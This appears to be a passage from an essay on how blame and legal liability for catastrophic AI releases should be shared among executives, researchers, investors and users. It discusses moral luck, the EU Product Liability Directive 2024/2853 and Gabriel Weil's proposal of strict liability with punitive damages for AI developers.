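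Dividing the expected deaths from a release equally among the people who worked on it is a poor way to measure each person's responsibility. If a release has a 1% chance of killing eight billion people and 4,000 people worked on it, this method assigns each person 20,000 expected deaths. Parfit showed the flaw with an example about saving lives. Suppose four people can save a hundred trapped miners by standing on a platform. You could be one of the four, or you could save ten other people by yourself while a fifth person takes your place. Equal division credits you with 25 lives if you join the four, but you should save the ten, because the miners will be saved either way. Splitting blame equally also assigns each person too little. If five directors vote to poison a river, each of them deserves much more than a fifth of the blame that one director would deserve for doing it alone.

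It is better to ask how much control each person had and what each knew. Executives decide whether to train and release models, and Häggström points out that they cannot plead ignorance of the risk. In 2023, Sam Altman described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", Dario Amodei put the risk at 10 to 25 percent, and both signed a public statement about extinction. They may have other defences, such as their belief that a rival would do worse.

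Researchers have less control, and people disagree sharply about whether they should take the job. Critics compare AI companies with the tobacco industry, whose products kill about eight million people a year. An AI catastrophe could kill everyone, and most researchers at the leading laboratories have heard the warnings, sometimes from their own bosses. Defenders reply that many of these researchers sincerely believe they are making the technology safer, whereas cigarette makers know their product kills. A sincere belief partly excuses a researcher only if she has examined it honestly, which is difficult when her salary and shares depend on her conclusion.

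Suppose a researcher thinks that taking a job has a 75% chance of making a catastrophe less likely and a 25% chance of making one more likely by the same amount. A consequentialist would tell her to take it if she has no better use for her time. Someone who accepts the constraint against doing harm would tell her to refuse if harm she causes counts more than three times as much as harm she prevents, because 0.25 × 3 equals 0.75. The kind of job also matters, because a person who secures a model against theft contributes less to the danger than one who makes it more capable. The careers charity 80,000 Hours advises against seriously harmful work in the great majority of cases, even when the benefits seem to outweigh the harm, but it regards some roles at AI companies as worth considering.

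Professional rules do little to settle what AI developers answer for. A doctor found guilty of malpractice can lose the right to practise, but Goetze observes that an engineer expelled from a computing association can keep working.

Investors make the work possible. A fund that provides billions and sits on the board has real control, while someone whose pension holds a few shares has almost none. Limited liability caps both investors' losses at the amount they invested, however many people a model kills, but doesn't cap their gains.

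Users control what they ask a model to do. Sparrow suggests that if makers disclose a system's limitations, those who deploy it anyway take over the responsibility. This is fair when a bank is warned that its model makes mistakes with accents, ignores the warning, and then refuses loans to honest customers. It is less fair if the warning is on page 200 of a system card and the bank's customers never saw it. Disclosure can shift blame from the developer to the bank, but it doesn't mean the customers agreed to the risk.

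### When a risky release ends well

Suppose two developers release equally dangerous models for the same reasons. Each model has a 2% chance of causing an accident that kills a thousand people, but only one of them does. Most people would blame that model's developer more, although the only difference is luck. Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams named this problem moral luck in 1976. It is troubling because people also tend to think that nobody can deserve more blame for something outside their control.

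Williams's best-known example is a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We expect him to feel something that a passenger would not, and we would think less of him if he didn't. But the driver took every care, whereas both developers knowingly took a serious risk. Zimmerman's answer fits their case better. He argues that the unlucky person is to blame for more things without being more to blame. The first developer is to blame for a thousand deaths and the second for none, but their decisions were equally bad.

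The lucky developer is therefore no less to blame for the release than the unlucky one. A consequentialist might still punish the unlucky developer more severely, because accidents are easier to detect than risks. This reason concerns which punishments work and does not show that the unlucky developer's decision was worse.

A good outcome is also only weak evidence that the risk was small. Suppose we think a release was equally likely to have carried a 2% or a 20% risk. If nothing goes wrong, the probability that the risk was 20% falls only from 50% to about 45%.

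Judging AI developers only by results would not work for the risk of human extinction. If a release killed everyone, nobody would be left to blame the developer. People can only judge developers whose releases did not cause extinction, so if they judge by results, they will never condemn a developer for taking that risk.

### Who pays

Courts have to decide who pays for an accident even when philosophers cannot agree on who is to blame. Under strict liability, a victim can recover without proving fault, as people sometimes can when a neighbour's cattle damage their crops. Goetze objects that this changes the subject, because strict liability doesn't help us judge the person who pays. That is true, but a victim with medical bills may care more about being compensated than about how that person is judged.

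The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Older products stay under the 1985 rules. A victim must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but need not show that the manufacturer was careless. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court must presume the defect or the causal link once the victim shows that it is likely, though the manufacturer can rebut the presumption.

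The manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available when the product reached the market or while it remained under the manufacturer's control. This defence resembles the responsibility gap, but it is hard to establish because it depends on what anyone could have discovered, even if the company itself knew less. A developer that described the danger in its own system card would struggle to establish it. Member states may keep existing laws that exclude the defence, and may exclude it for particular kinds of product when the public interest justifies it.

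The directive also leaves large gaps. Only individuals can claim under it, for death, injury, and damage to their property or private data, so Hugging Face could not have claimed as a company. It also exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity, which would protect a volunteer but not necessarily a company that publishes model weights to win business. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove when AI was involved, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

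In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil goes further and proposes that American courts treat training and deploying advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives, for which people are liable no matter how careful they were. He also addresses the problem that no company could pay for the worst disasters, a weakness that ordinary strict liability shares with blame.

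Suppose a release has a 1% chance of an accident costing $1 billion and a 0.01% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, after which nobody could collect damages. The expected cost is $10 million for the accident and $100 million for the catastrophe, but a developer that expects to pay only for the accident will ignore the $100 million. Weil would let courts add punitive damages after smaller accidents that could have been much worse. In this example, an extra $10 billion after the accident would raise the developer's expected payment to the full $110 million.

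His scheme makes developers pay for the risk they took, not just the harm that happened, as they should if the argument about moral luck is right. It does so imperfectly, since a developer that never has the smaller accident pays nothing. Critics can also object that developers receive only part of the benefit of their models, so charging them for all of the harm might stop some releases that would do more good than harm. This objection is serious for a medical model that might injure a few patients and cure many. It is weaker when a court would have to guess at the chance of a catastrophe, because the developer that wants to take the risk is usually best placed to reduce the uncertainty.
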